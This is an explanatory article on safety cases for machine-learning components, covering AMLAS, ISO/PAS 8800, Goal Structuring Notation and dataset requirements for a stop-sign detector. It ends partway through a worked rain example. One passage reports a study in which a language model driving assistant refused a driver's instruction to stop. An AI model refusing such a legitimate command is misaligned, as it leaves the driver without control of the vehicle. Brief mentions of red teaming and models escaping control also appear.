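# Data-based safety assurance for machine learning when the integrator cannot see the training data

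## Safety cases, learned components and bought-in models

In data-based safety assurance, part of the argument that a system is safe rests on the data used to develop its machine-learning component. Engineers start from hazards (situations that could lead to harm) and work out what the component must do to control them. They then gather datasets that match these requirements and show that the datasets cover the conditions in which the system will operate. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, both take this approach.

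The argument is easiest to make for an organisation that collects its own data. Many organisations now start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on broad data. A large, general-purpose pretrained model is called a foundation model. The supplier is the organisation that trained the model and released or sold it, and the integrator is the organisation that builds it into a product. The integrator has to argue that the product is safe, but usually cannot inspect the supplier's data.

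### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Other British industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this history with a shift in regulation from prescribing means to setting goals, on the reasoning that whoever develops or operates a system is best placed to decide how to meet them. That reasoning weakens when a central component comes from a supplier who withholds its details.

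A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 warned that safety cases can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they work. A well-constructed safety case does at least make missing evidence easy to find.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a claim and takes the shape of a rectangle. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. A context element fixes the conditions under which the claim holds. Here is a minimal example for a camera-based detector of road stop signs, adapted from the worked example of Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*:

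```
GOAL G1 (rectangle)                     CONTEXT C1 (rounded box)
The detector correctly detects    ──▷   UK roads, within the stated
stop signs on the planned path          ranges of rain, fog, glare,
in 95% of frames where one              light, obscuration and
stands within 80 metres.                damage to the sign.
        │
        ▼
SOLUTION Sn1 (circle)
Results of tests on data that
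the developers never saw.
```

The solid arrow means that the evidence supports the claim, and the hollow one links the claim to its context. The claim means very little without that context, because 95% on clear mornings is not equivalent to 95% in fog. In driving, a system's operational design domain (ODD) is the full set of conditions it is designed for.

Larger arguments also need strategies. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how several smaller claims together support a larger one. For the detector, it might be "argue over each weather condition", with separate goals beneath it for clear weather, rain and fog. The standard does not allow a strategy to connect directly to a solution, so each branch must reach a definite claim before any evidence is attached.

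An integrator with missing data will also need two other GSN symbols. The hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has yet argued for, and the oval with a letter A holds an assumption, which is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. Such an oval could contain "The supplier's training images were representative of British roads", and the diagram would be valid GSN even if the statement were false. As the Safety-Critical Systems Club makes clear, the notation records an argument and does not establish its truth.

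### Data in place of a specification

In conventional software, engineers refine a safety requirement in steps until they can implement it in code. A reviewer can then trace a line that limits braking force back to the requirement it implements. A learned stop-sign detector has no such line, because nobody knows how to write down a rule that takes the more than six million numbers in a high-definition video frame and determines whether the frame contains a stop sign.

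Supervised learning uses examples instead. Developers assemble pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the correct answer, here the position and type of every sign in the image. They assume that some unknown function f produced the answers, so y = f(x). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to find a function h close to f. It does this by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far h's outputs are from the correct answers. A conventional specification would have described f, but in machine learning only the examples represent it. This is what Paterson and colleagues mean when they say that representative datasets replace detailed software specifications.

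Data can only partly replace written requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, observe that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of the appeal of machine learning, but becomes a serious difficulty for rare events such as accidents. No developer can practicably film hundreds of small children running out in front of fast cars. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, make the more general point that training data cannot realistically be large enough to capture every situation. AMLAS therefore keeps written safety requirements for the component, like the 95% figure above, and uses data to bridge the gap between the written requirement and the finished model. Examples specify behaviour least well in rare conditions, which are often the ones a safety case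 must address.

Not having the training data is a bigger problem than not having a design document. Without a specification, a reviewer of ordinary software can still read the source code. A reviewer who has a neural network's file can inspect its parameters, but can't tell from them how a sign detector will respond to a faded sign at dusk.

### The datasets and their names

The supplier uses pretraining data to train the original model, and the integrator uses fine-tuning data to train the received model further for its own task. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues suggest that the developers might fine-tune a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck. Because the driving scenes are similar, the network's weights (its learned parameters) should already be close to the ones the developers want, which makes training faster. The detector would then depend partly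 on the truck's images, but the reason given for reusing the network is a belief that the scenes are similar, which the developers can hold without looking at those images.

| Dataset | Use | Who holds it when the model comes from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Training the original model | Supplier |
| Fine-tuning data | Training the received model further for one task | Integrator |
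| Development data | AMLAS's name for all the data that go into creating a model | Supplier and integrator, each with its own part |
| Internal test data | Comparing candidate models during development | Integrator, for the models it fine-tunes |
| Verification data | Checking the finished model against its safety requirements | A team at the integrator, separate from the developers |

The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning developers and safety engineers use it differently. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that developers use the training set to optimise a model's weights and the validation set to optimise its hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. Safety engineers usually describe validation as checking that you are building the right system, and verification as checking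 that you are building the system right (*A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, 2025). A safety engineer who reads that a model "performed well on the validation data" may therefore take this as evidence that the model suits its purpose, when it means only that the model did well on data its developers used to tune it.

AMLAS avoids the clash by grouping machine learning's training and validation sets under development data. It still uses "validate" both for checking that the written safety requirements capture what the system needs and for checking that datasets meet the data requirements, which state the properties a dataset must have. By the slogan, checking a dataset against a written requirement looks more like verification. However, *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* cites authors who find the slogan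 insufficient and want to separate, for instance, the validation of requirements from the validation of systems.

Verification data also differ from an ordinary machine-learning test set. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Both sources insist that developers never see the test or verification set. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a developer can always find a model that passes one known example without fixing the wider fault behind it. An integrator can hide its verification data from its own developers, but it usually cannot tell whether the supplier's pretraining data already included the same images or near copies of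 them.

### Four levels of access

How much an integrator can find out about a model depends on what the supplier provides. At the most closed level, the integrator has only an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, and the model may run on the supplier's servers or inside a sealed camera unit. The integrator can test such a model extensively and put monitors around it.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) found faults in large language models without seeing their training data. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that uses a large language model to turn a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the vehicle, and ran 30 commands through each of four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer, far too long for steering. Such tests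 do not show what in the training produced the refusal. Feakins and colleagues present their results as evidence that such failures exist, and do not estimate how often they would occur in daily driving.

With downloadable weights, the integrator can also freeze one version of the model, fine-tune it, and run analyses that need the network itself. One such analysis is formal verification, which can prove mathematically that, for example, small changes to an input will not change the output. Paterson and colleagues caution that formal verification techniques do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. None of these methods recovers the pretraining data, so the integrator still cannot count how many images showed a stop sign in heavy fog.

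If the supplier publishes the data along with the weights, the integrator can do that counting, although it did not choose the data. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues consider a similar case in which a developer reuses JAAD, an open dataset of pedestrians. JAAD has extensive labels and shows pedestrians in many poses, but it covers only a limited range of crossing types, so the developer may have to justify its use for the intended roads. An integrator with published pretraining data can attempt a similar justification, but it also has to trust that the published data are exactly the data that produced the weights it downloaded.

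Unlike the other arrangements, a contract gives the integrator promises to enforce rather than files to inspect. A supplier might agree to answer questions about its data, or to admit an auditor, without releasing the weights or the data. An integrator with only interface access and a good contract could therefore know more about the training data than one with the weights and no contract. It would still be limited to what the supplier recorded at the time.

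### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, traces how component faults could combine into a hazard, and controls the risk largely through the architecture, for example with redundant parts. The controls needed depend on the context. A humanoid robot that handles frail people in a care home needs limits on its force, while in a factory the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch it off before maintenance staff approach.

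Upstream safety work assesses general-purpose models before anyone has chosen an application. It typically examines whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon or escape human control, using evaluations and red teaming, in which experts attack the model to find its weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues note that downstream targets may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas in upstream evaluations, attacks on a model's safeguards succeed at rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out. Downstream work needs visibility of the design, which an integrator may not have for a supplier's model.

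Feakins and colleagues adopt the distinction and tie it more closely to who controls what. They define an upstream model as one that its supplier built for many contexts, and whose data and training decisions the downstream developer cannot control. These two properties often occur together, but the lack of control is the one that undermines an argument from data, and it can occur alone. A supplier could sell a stop-sign detector made only for cars, and the integrator would have no more say over its training images than over those of a foundation model.

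The mismatch appears in the safety case that Habli and colleagues propose. Their argument for a purpose-specific model concentrates on justifying the training and testing datasets, while their argument for a general-purpose model draws on evaluations, audits and red teaming. An optional link joins the two arguments when a purpose-specific model builds on a general-purpose one. An integrator that fine-tunes a general vision model into a stop-sign detector must therefore justify datasets, but the link provides evidence about dangerous capabilities. Even strong evidence of that kind may not cover operating conditions such as fog on British roads.

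The integrator can test whether the detector finds the stop signs in a given set of frames by running it on them. Checking whether the development data included every relevant combination of rain, glare and obscuration requires looking at that data, and the integrator holds only part of it. Claims about redundancy are harder to classify. An integrator might add a second detector from another supplier as a safeguard, but McDermid and colleagues expect two models that learned from the same data to share similar limitations, so even this claim can depend on images the integrator has never seen. Which claims in a safety case need knowledge of the training data, and which can an integrator support by other means?

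## How AMLAS derives data from safety requirements

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues help answer that question by listing each claim about data and the evidence that should support it.

AMLAS has six stages. Engineers set the scope of the component's safety case, write safety requirements for the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it on unseen data, and deploy it in the system. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks that the engineers fill in for their own system. The completed patterns form the component's safety case.

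Engineers often have to go back a stage. For instance, if internal tests show that a detector fails more often in bright sunlight, they may return to data management and collect more sunlit images. The requirements for the whole system come from a separate hazard analysis, and the stage 1 pattern includes an explicit assumption that this analysis identified the right ones.

### From a missed stop sign to a score

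In the stop-sign example, the main hazard is that the vehicle misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the vehicle is likely to meet in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames need a detection, and how early, for the vehicle to stop comfortably. Three requirements for the component result:

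- **SR1:** the detector correctly finds and locates a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the chance that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the intermediate steps, so the thresholds are best read as illustrations. The thresholds also depend on the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames per second, a detector with a false-detection rate just under 1% would still falsely detect a stop sign about every three seconds. This is tolerable only if the software that makes the driving decisions waits until a sign has been detected in several frames.

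Missed detections can also cluster, because fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, only if the misses were independent. An average rate is therefore not enough, since a detector could satisfy SR1 overall while almost all of its permitted misses fell on a few foggy junctions.

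Stage 2 turns these requirements into measures that suit a machine-learning model. Object detectors usually draw a box around each object they find, and intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box P fits the true box T:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes overlap by 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its IoU is above a chosen cut-off.

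Mean average precision (mAP) then combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. It falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or puts boxes in the wrong place. The performance requirement, MLR1, sets a minimum mAP of 0.90 for stop signs, and the robustness requirement, MLR2, requires the detector to maintain that minimum across a list of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

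An mAP of 0.90 does not automatically satisfy the three original requirements, so Paterson and colleagues expect the engineers to justify the threshold. Even this early step uses the development data. For position, they propose calculating real distances from the development images and showing that a box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs the converse: a box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit must also count against the mAP. That is not obvious, because a ten-pixel error represents more metres for a distant sign than for a near one.

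### What the data must be like

Stage 3, data management, has four activities: defining the data requirements, generating the data, validating the data and building the argument. The data requirements must address four properties.

Relevance is how closely the data match the setting where the model will work. Aerial photographs of roads are irrelevant to a car's detector because no car camera has that viewpoint. X-ray images from machines that British hospitals do not use could teach a diagnostic model for those hospitals to rely on the wrong image artefacts. Completeness is how fully the data cover the measurable dimensions of the setting, such as the range of light levels on a road.

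Accuracy concerns errors in the data, especially in the labels that give the correct answer for each example. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal diagnosis by Krause and colleagues, in which three specialists first labelled cases by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels.

Balance describes how samples are distributed. A dataset can have equal numbers of samples in each class and still be unbalanced in another respect. In the data behind DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male, although the model was meant for both sexes. Balance also differs from completeness. A single photograph of a stop sign in thick fog may make a dataset more complete, but a model is unlikely to learn much about fog from it.

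For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements and sketch the evidence for each.

| Data requirement | Property | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1:** images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | Relevance | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| **DR2:** every road sign in the images is one that British roads use | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the developers remove those with irrelevant signs |
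| **DR3:** each box encloses the entire stop sign, even if something obscures part of it | Accuracy | Labelling staff receive training, and the team checks a random sample of boxes |
| **DR4:** every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Balance | The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs |
| **DR5:** samples exist for each viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so the developers add synthetic images |

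Not all of this evidence is strong. DR2 covers only the signs, so a dataset can satisfy it and still consist entirely of German streets, where traffic drives on the right and stop signs usually stand on the other side of the road. Merging the wildlife warnings to satisfy DR4 balances the classes by redefining them. That is probably harmless for stop signs, but it would matter if the vehicle had to respond differently to deer and ducks. Paterson and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not a finished safety case, but it shows that satisfying a weak data requirement provides only weak evidence of safety.

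AMLAS therefore includes a data requirements justification report, in which the engineers explain why data with these properties should be good enough. They may rely on expert review, statistical analysis or both.

### Generating and validating the datasets

The developers then generate three separate datasets: development data, internal test data and verification data. Generation involves collection, preprocessing and augmentation.

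Collection may mean driving a camera car around or reusing an existing dataset. Developers who reuse a dataset have to explain why it transfers to the new setting. Preprocessing includes labelling and filling in missing values. Hawkins and colleagues cite reports that 30% to 80% of values are missing in clinical data, and give the example of a team that estimates missing blood-pressure readings from patients' ages. Augmentation adds data that would be too dangerous, expensive or rare to collect. For example, a team might rotate each chest X-ray in steps of one degree to prepare a model for patients lying slightly askew.

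Choices like these can be hard to detect in the finished data. An estimated blood pressure looks the same as a measured one unless someone marked it as an estimate. AMLAS therefore has developers keep a data generation log of what they decided at each step and why. The log shows how they arrived at their dataset, out of the many that could meet the same requirements.

In the validation activity, the team checks all three datasets against the data requirements and justifies any shortfall. Synthetic data need particular care because every simulator simplifies the world. If the developers add artificial rain to photographs taken in dry weather to satisfy DR5, they also have to show that the difference between artificial and real rain does not matter for safety. Label checks are more routine; a team might require three people to agree on each label, or ask an expert to review a random sample.

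### Counting the combinations

Completeness is the hardest property to demonstrate, because conditions multiply. The robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector covers six features:

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
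| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. DR5 covers only the viable ones, and Paterson and colleagues do not specify which those are. Headlights cause glare at night, for example, so the engineers could not rule out glare in the dark just because there is no sun. They would need another reason to remove those 4 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, which would leave 1,296.

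The 2021 guidance has a larger total for a similar problem. Its example system sorts road signs into 43 classes, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Most of the difference comes from counting the sign classes. Without them, the guidance has 392 combinations of conditions, fewer than a quarter of the 1,728 in the later paper. If each of 43 classes had to appear in all 1,728, the total would be 74,304.

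These totals depend heavily on which features engineers list and how many levels they give each one. The 2021 example treats weather as a single list, so it has no entry for rain and fog together. The 2025 table separates rain from fog but leaves out snow, which the earlier example includes. A dataset could therefore contain all 1,728 combinations without one snowy image. The guidance has eight levels of occlusion, while the later table has three levels of obscuration. Using eight there would raise the total from 1,728 to 4,608. Hawkins and colleagues ask for an argument to support the levels whenever engineers divide a continuous quantity into steps, and Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification of the list of features. Without both, coverage may be high only because the engineers left out features or used too few levels.

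A systematic check can still find gaps that nobody would notice by browsing. In the guidance's example, it might show that the dataset has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Paterson and colleagues report a shortage of images with high levels of rain, which is a gap in one level of one feature. DR5 is stricter, since a dataset with many images of heavy rain may have none in which the sign is also damaged and the light is poor. Hawkins and colleagues accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems. The developers then have to identify the missing combinations and explain why the gaps are acceptable, which they can do only if they know what the data contain.

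### The data argument

The fourth activity assembles this material into an argument. The diagram below follows the 2021 numbering because the 2025 paper labels two of the claims "G2.2" and "G2.3", which it also uses for different claims in stage 2. Claims G3.4 to G3.7 come from the 2025 paper.

```
G3.1  The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  │
 S3.1  Argue over the data requirements.
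  │
  ├── G3.2  The data requirements are strong enough to make
  │         an acceptable model possible.
  │           └── Evidence: data requirements justification report
  │
  └── G3.3  The datasets meet the data requirements.
        │     (context: data generation log)
        │
       S3.2  Argue over each type of data requirement.
        ├── G3.4  Relevance ──────── Evidence: validation results
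        ├── G3.5  Completeness ───── Evidence: validation results
        ├── G3.6  Accuracy ───────── Evidence: validation results
        └── G3.7  Balance ────────── Evidence: validation results
```

The top claim, G3.1, covers all three datasets. It has two parts, G3.2 about the written requirements and G3.3 about the datasets themselves. The argument needs both because the datasets could meet poor requirements or fall short of good ones. A further element, J3.1, justifies the choice of property types.

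The two versions of AMLAS differ on G3.3. Hawkins and colleagues want all three datasets to satisfy the data requirements, while Paterson and colleagues do not require the verification data to be balanced or complete, because they emphasise difficult cases. Engineers can avoid a contradiction by stating which dataset each requirement applies to. DR4, which requires equal numbers for every sign, would then apply to the development data but not the verification data.

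G3.2 claims only that developers could use data like these to produce a model that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet them. Developers could choose an unsuitable network or train it badly, and even a well-trained network may pick up on the wrong details. In the stop-sign example, the engineers would have to explain why images that satisfy DR1 to DR5 contain enough information for some detector to reach an mAP of 0.90 across the listed conditions.

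If this claim is taken literally, one successful model would be enough to prove it. The developers presumably have a model that passes by the end of testing, so the question is why anyone should still argue about the data.

### What the data argument adds to test results

In stage 2 of AMLAS, claim G2.2 is that the model meets its safety requirements, and verification supports this claim directly. Hawkins and colleagues attach the data argument to G2.2 at an assurance claim point, a place in a GSN diagram where the reader needs a further reason for confidence. Their reasoning follows ordinary software practice, in which assessors examine how a team developed a program as well as whether it passed its tests.

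Two stop-sign detectors can get the same score on a verification set that contains no badly damaged signs in fog, even if one team's development data included many such images and the other's included none. A reviewer would have reason to prefer the first detector, but could not tell this from the test scores. Hawkins and colleagues name a lack of feature coverage in the development data as one cause of a model's failure to generalise, or perform well on new inputs. The data argument makes that cause less likely in conditions that the tests did not cover.

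It is unclear how much confidence the data argument should add. A network can train on thousands of foggy images and still perform badly in fog, and where a test set covers a condition thoroughly, the results are better evidence than any description of the training data. The data argument therefore matters most for rare combinations of conditions that have few test samples. AMLAS has no formula for converting coverage into a lower probability of failure, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective as an open question, so G3.2 currently rests largely on expert judgement.

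The data argument also supports the test results, because G3.1 includes the verification data. If the labels in the verification set are wrong, or its images come from the wrong kind of road, a good score is weak evidence of safety. An integrator can usually make this part of the argument itself, since it collects its own verification data.

### Which models AMLAS covers

The 2021 AMLAS guidance is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the model goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues thought that it might also help with other kinds of machine learning, particularly its material on safety requirements and data management. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues kept the focus on supervised learning and specified that they meant traditional components, such as neural networks for classification, and not generative models, such as large language models. Both versions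 cover only the machine-learning component, so engineers have to combine AMLAS with other methods for the whole system.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Often there is no fixed dataset to inspect, because the model generates its own experience in a simulator. The paper keeps the four data properties but applies them to the way the model gains this experience. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness). Its inputs to the model should resemble those of the deployed system (relevance), and training should return to particular situations often enough (balance). A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets.

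Imrie and colleagues tried the extension on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random verification trials, the vehicle succeeded 60.8% of the time and averaged about 16 steps in those zones. In 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, it succeeded 57.6% of the time and averaged about 23 steps. With so few trials, neither success rate is far enough from 60% to show whether the vehicle meets that requirement, but the 23-step average is a clearer failure. They recommend going back to stage 3 and revising the plans. The study covers only one simulated example and leaves a test on a physical robot to future work.

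Before this extension, a team had applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended a sudden, large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Guided by AMLAS, the team changed the model's input features and loss function, and the model's rate fell to 8%. This is encouraging for the method overall, but the improvement came from the model-learning stage, so it is not evidence that the data argument works.

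AMLAS does not appear to have an equivalent extension for large language models. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page links to case studies on wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment, but lists no version for language models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025, *What's Your Context*) warn that the complex development of general-purpose AI can fall outside the specific contexts that established assurance methods cover.

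A stop-sign detector fine-tuned from a general-purpose vision model still has a narrow purpose, and supervised fine-tuning on labelled road images fits AMLAS well. But AMLAS's development data include the pretraining images. On a plain reading, the requirements for British signs and for every viable combination of conditions would then also apply to those images, which the supplier may have collected without considering any particular road.

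## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's own specification for AI and resembles AMLAS in its treatment of data. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish with less consensus than a full International Standard needs.

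ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page document, although it is labelled "publicly available", and offers a free preview of the contents list and introduction. This section takes the scope, the clause headings and the relation to older standards from ISO's public pages. The requirements on data come second-hand from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a free report from the British standards body BSI. Richard Hawkins also led the AMLAS guidance. The dataset properties and the stages of the dataset lifecycle come from *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

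### Failures with and without a fault

Two older standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which can come from random hardware failures or from systematic mistakes in design and code. It applies, for example, if a memory error corrupts the stop-sign detector's weights and the detector misses a sign. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when the detector misses a half-hidden sign in fog. Gaps in training data mostly cause the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers.

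ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI without replacing either. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 because its safety does not depend on awareness of the surroundings. Within a component, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the AI model and the AI system around it under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code that resizes each video frame stays under ISO 26262.

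A low rating under ISO 26262 may not exempt a developer from the data requirements. That standard rates functions by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could recover. The lowest rating, QM (quality management), brings no special safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a car on an ordinary road beside a motorway. Its perception system places it on the motorway and offers the driver hands-off driving. The function is rated QM, yet the mistake could cause life-threatening injuries even though every part works as designed. They argue that ISO 21448 should be applied in full to such a component and, if that analysis finds a hazard, ISO/PAS 8800 as well. This is one constructed example, but it shows why an integrator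 should check for hazards that arise without a malfunction before skipping the data work.

### From the vehicle to the dataset

The specification leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle's engineers, who allocate safety requirements to the AI system, which includes the model and any processing around it. Under clause 9, the developers define the input space. For the stop-sign detector, the input space is the ODD plus technical properties of the images, such as resolution. The developers also refine the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements and trace each one to its origin. Clause 10 covers the choice of technology and architecture, clause 11 data, clause 12 verification and validation, clause 13 safety analysis of the AI system, and clause 14 its operation on the road.

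According to Hawkins, the developers must also tell the vehicle's engineers if the AI system falls short of a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space. Skoglund and colleagues mention difficulty in finding suitable data as one reason for such a report. The engineers can then restrict the operating conditions or add a different kind of sensor.

Clause 11, as Hawkins restates it, requires developers to define a lifecycle for every dataset they use to develop the system. They must identify the properties that make the data safe to use, analyse the datasets for insufficiencies, and write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies. Each dataset requirement must connect to an AI safety requirement. The developers must produce four work products: the lifecycle, evidence from each of its phases, evidence from the safety analyses, and a specification of the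 dataset requirements.

The lifecycle that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce in their dataset paper follows the V-model, a common engineering scheme that pairs each stage of design with a later check. Here is how it might apply to the stop-sign detector:

| Phase | Work | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the data must be like | Stop signs at every level of rain |
| Design | Choose sources, data types and metadata | Winter drives plus a simulator, with the rain level recorded for each image |
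| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | Drive the routes, run the simulator and draw the boxes |
| Verification | Check the data against the written requirements | Count the images at each level of rain |
| Validation | Check that the data suit the intended use | Find out whether simulated rain resembles rain on the car's own camera |
| Maintenance | Revise the data as conditions change | Add images when road authorities redesign a sign |

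ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS use different vocabulary. In AMLAS, checking the number of images against a requirement would be part of data validation. An integrator that receives a supplier's "data validation report" therefore has to find out which scheme the supplier followed.

The specification lists more dataset properties than AMLAS. Abbaspour and colleagues name nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness requires the data and metadata to cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the input. Independence means information does not leak from one dataset to another through shared sources or collection methods. A team violates independence by putting neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and the test data, or by filming both sets in the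 same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public driving datasets in which the measured performance of mapping methods dropped significantly once the researchers separated the sets by location.

### Searching a dataset for hazards

Dataset safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's sixteen pages, judging by the contents list. Engineers apply it to the requirements, design and implementation, with methods already used in safety engineering for machinery and software. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four of these methods.

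A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For the stop-sign detector, analysts might use these to identify a lack of night images, less heavy rain than the roads have, or a wrong label on a partly hidden sign. Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Its top event could be a missed sign at a foggy junction, with a shortage of foggy images and badly drawn boxes among the causes. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from failures at each step of the data work to their consequences. If labelling staff skip signs behind branches, the network learns to treat such signs as background. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines interactions and can find hazards that no single faulty step would explain, such as a shift between conditions in the data and on the road.

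None of AMLAS's four data activities is an analysis of this kind, so ISO/PAS 8800 adds a substantial requirement here. The analysis is also demanding, because HAZOP relies on expert judgement and the quality of a fault tree depends on the list of hazards at its top. An integrator could hold a HAZOP on a supplier's pretraining data without seeing any of it, and might produce a sensible list of suspected problems. It would need the data or the supplier's records to find out which of them are real.

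The analysis informs the dataset requirements, but the published examples of these are weaker than the method. They are easy to verify but do little to ensure that the data covers the conditions that matter most. One requirement in Abbaspour and colleagues' paper sets a minimum of 10,000 fully annotated images. Their checks correctly reject a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but 10,000 annotated images of empty roads at noon would pass. They ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the ODD but give no calculation. Another requirement limits the occlusion of pedestrians to 70%, and the tests confirm that 69.9% passes and 70.1% fails. A dataset in which every pedestrian was in full view would also pass.

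### Heavy rain in the BSI use case

Hawkins works through the specification with a road-sign detector that has essentially the same safety, performance and data requirements as the AMLAS example. Following rain through the documents shows how a safety requirement becomes a property of a dataset, and what evidence the developers end up with:

```
SR1       Find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
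   │
   ▼
MLR2      Keep the mean average precision at 0.90 or more across
          the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light,
          obscuration and damage.
   │
   ▼
DR5       Have samples for each viable combination of these levels.
   │
   ▼
Check     Too few samples show heavy rain.
   │
   ▼
Remedy    Add synthetic rain with a generative AI model.
   │
   ▼
Evidence  Random samples of the synthetic images are relevant
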